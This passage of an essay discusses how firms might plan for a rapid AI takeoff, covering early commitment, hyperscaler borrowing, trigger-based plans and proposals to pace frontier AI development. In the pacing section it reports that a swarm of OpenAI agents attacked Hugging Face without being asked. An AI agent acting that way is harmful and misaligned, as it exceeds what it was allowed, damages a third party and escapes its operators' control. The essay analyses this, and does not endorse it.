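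Some companies might prefer to leave such choices to AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* finds no AI system in use that sets strategy from start to finish, though companies use AI to draft proposals and forecast demand. The paper models an industry in which every firm delegates its strategy to an AI. The AI systems become almost perfect at predicting the results of the strategies they use, but they learn nothing about the ones they never try. Profits can stay high, so managers have little reason to interfere. A takeoff could catch such an industry unprepared, because the strategies that would work best then might be ones no firm had tried.

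### The case for committing early

The calculation in favour of waiting did not include competitors. With a 30% chance of the fast case, waiting loses its advantage if the year's delay costs the software company more than about 11% of the income it would have earned later. A competitor that launched first could easily take that much.

In *Commitment* (1991), Pankaj Ghemawat argues that lasting differences in firms' performance come from a few large decisions that are expensive to reverse. If rivals could make the same decision later at the same cost, it would bring no lasting advantage. A firm that keeps all its options open may therefore never own anything its rivals lack. Flexibility also costs money from the start. Short leases usually cost more per month than long ones, suppliers charge for the right to cancel, and software that works with several AI models takes longer to write than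 software for one.

In a takeoff, committing early would be most valuable for work that AI can't speed up, such as clinical trials, and least valuable for code that a rival could soon rewrite in weeks. A firm can therefore sensibly commit to a trial, a site or a power connection while paying to keep the option of changing its software plans.

### The cloud companies' borrowing

The largest cloud companies are committing huge sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised more than $370 billion in the American bond market between January and early November 2026, according to the German article *Euro-Unternehmensanleihen*. That was about a fifth of all borrowing there by companies with good credit ratings. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week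 and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*).

These companies see the demand for AI computing more directly than almost anyone, so their spending is good evidence that they expect much more of it. It is weaker evidence that they expect a takeoff, since ordinary growth in AI use could also pay for the data centres. Their main risk is that demand falls short of what they expect. The software company has the opposite problem, because its product fails if AI improves too quickly.

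Some of the debt will last longer than any plan for AI. In 2025, Alphabet sold bonds in euros that mature as late as 2054, long after today's chips will have been scrapped. A long loan can still protect the borrower, which has to keep paying interest but doesn't have to find new lenders in a bad year.

Lenders have asked for only a little more in return. The average premium over government bonds paid by American technology companies with good credit ratings rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08 in the autumn of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). Lenders evidently expect these companies to repay them from other businesses if the data centres earn less than expected.

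CoreWeave, which mainly rents out computing power for AI, has no such cushion. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that the yield on bonds CoreWeave had issued at 9.67% jumped to 15%. A large commitment is much cheaper to finance for a company that could survive being wrong.

Amazon has also kept some flexibility by arranging a credit line of up to about $80 billion for equipment between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The amount it borrows will depend on how much it orders and when, which gives it something close to a real option on part of its expansion. Leases and guarantees are harder to escape. Moltzen cites a Federal Reserve count of more than $3 trillion of them that don't appear as debt on the balance sheets of companies building data centres.

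Whether a data centre gained value in a takeoff would depend on how the price of AI work changed. If better software let each chip do ten times as much work, the chip would earn twice as much as before if the price of that work fell to a fifth, but half as much if it fell to a twentieth. Higher earnings are more likely if people find many new uses for cheap AI, or if developers compete for chips to run experiments.

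Assets such as power connections, chip factories and laboratories for physical tests are more likely than chips to gain value, because AI makes them more useful but can't quickly produce more of them. But their owners might not keep the whole gain, since a government could tax them or ration electricity.

### Plans with triggers

A firm that wants to commit to some things and wait on others needs to know when to change course. One way is to set triggers, each of which pairs a warning sign with an action that the firm has chosen in advance. The software company might use these:

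| Warning sign | Action | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| A new model rebuilds half of the product's main features in a test | Stop work on those features | A monthly test and a budget paid in stages |
| Two of the ten largest customers start building their own version | Charge for completed work instead of for each user | A new contract and price list |
| A leading developer's rate of progress doubles again | Sign nothing that lasts more than a year | Rights to cancel existing leases |
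| A supplier keeps its best model for itself | Move to another supplier | Software that already works with both |

A firm can easily miss its customers' decisions to replace its product until their contracts end. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where possible, to improve security, and that Claude had sped up the work. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Anthropic is better at this kind of work than most customers and has stronger reasons for secrecy. Still, a software vendor could learn a lot by asking its largest customers whether they are doing the same.

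Preparing early matters because a takeoff might not leave time to do it later. A plan that can withstand two years of progress at the 2026 pace would last about ten weeks if that pace jumped tenfold. Suppose a company needs a month to notice the jump, a month to get board approval and two months to renegotiate its leases. It would finish about seven weeks too late. If the board had approved the response beforehand and the leases already included a right to cancel, the company would need little more than the month it took to notice.

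Sytsma similarly advises countries to prepare options before they need them and to accept that they may have less time to use them than an ordinary policy cycle allows. In the simulations with self-improving technology, acting earlier roughly doubled the success rate of strong restrictions on the leader, to about 25%. Sytsma warns that waiting for certainty is itself a choice, and that the harm from waiting grows at an accelerating rate. A firm can't restrict a rival's chip supply as a government can, so only the reasoning about timing applies to firms.

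Sytsma would also have countries watch the feedback that widens a lead, such as how fast AI use is growing and how much income is reinvested in hardware, instead of waiting for milestones. Countries would need separate plans for a lead that comes from self-improving research and one that comes from reinvested income. A trailing AI developer could similarly match its plan to the source of the leader's advantage. It might look for partners to share research if the leader has better methods, but if the leader is buying up the world's computing power, it needs to sign its own contracts for that power first.

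A firm that acts early will also sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a takeoff begins in a given year, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of years with a takeoff and 20% of years without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a takeoff is only 33%. If a second, independent sign of the same quality also appears, the chance rises to 69%. One sign might therefore justify a cheap step, such as refusing long leases, while closing a product line should require two. However, benchmark scores and developers' statements aren't fully independent, because both may reflect the same new model.

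### Whether preparation would help

A sceptic could reply that preparation cannot save a firm that has fallen behind in a takeoff. This may well be true of a developer trying to regain the lead. Even early action failed about three-quarters of the time in Sytsma's simulations of self-improving technology, and a company has fewer ways to hold back a rival than a country does.

Most firms don't need to catch up with the leading AI company. In the example, the maintenance product fails in the fast case whatever the company does, but the company loses $5 million if it waited and $59 million if it didn't. That $54 million could determine whether it can afford to try something else. Firms can also pay down debt, or sell a threatened business while buyers still value it. A sale requires a buyer who is less worried about AI than the seller, so it can't work for every firm in an industry at once.

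There may also be futures in which a takeoff ruins the firm whatever it does. Those futures give managers no reason to prefer one defence over another, so they should choose based on the futures where the choice matters. The possibility of unavoidable ruin is at most a reason to value this year's profits more than distant ones, and the obsolescence rate already accounts for that.

### Agreements to limit the pace

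Firms would have more time if AI developers agreed to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a slowdown so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

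Amodei's plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. He argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time while letting developers keep their commercial advantage.

That argument depends on rivals slowing down together. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls this a substantial sacrifice when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and nobody else waited, it would give up half its lead. Anthropic warned investors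 in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Mynavi News reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety and security research.

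A compulsory wait would set a minimum generation time. Suppose a developer could otherwise produce a new generation every month:

| Compulsory wait | Time per generation | Generations per year | Generations in a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 12 | 6 |
| 14 days | 1.5 months | 8 | 4 |
| 60 days | 3 months | 4 | 2 |
| 90 days | 4 months | 3 | 1.5 |

The real effect would be smaller, because the developer could keep using its previous model for research during the wait. But if such rules held progress to three times the 2026 pace instead of ten times, the plan that lasts ten weeks would last eight months, and a follower six months behind would face a 32-fold gap in effective compute instead of a 100,000-fold one.

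OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes a different kind of limit, based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. This would be harder to plan around than a fixed wait because nobody would know how long the limit would last. Developers would keep accumulating chips and ideas in the meantime, so progress could be unusually fast once they lifted it. Other firms would therefore need to follow the monitoring research as closely as the models.

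Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would give a software vendor some time, but the shock would be larger when the models were released. It would help a trailing developer very little, since the leaders could still use the models for their own research.

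Such agreements may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to reduce output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such a deal. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, the press reported a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

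Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of that division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not be making an agreement with one another.

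Governments have given little sign that they would impose a slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since backed something like Amodei's first step, in an accord that he says recommends embedded evaluators across the industry.

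Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether developers were keeping their promises. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see when the run begins. Evaluators could check, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

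A firm that relies on an agreement between developers should treat it as another assumption to test, and make its collapse a trigger for changing the plan. If one developer withdrew, the others would have a strong reason to follow. The firm's eight months could then shrink to ten weeks without any new discovery.
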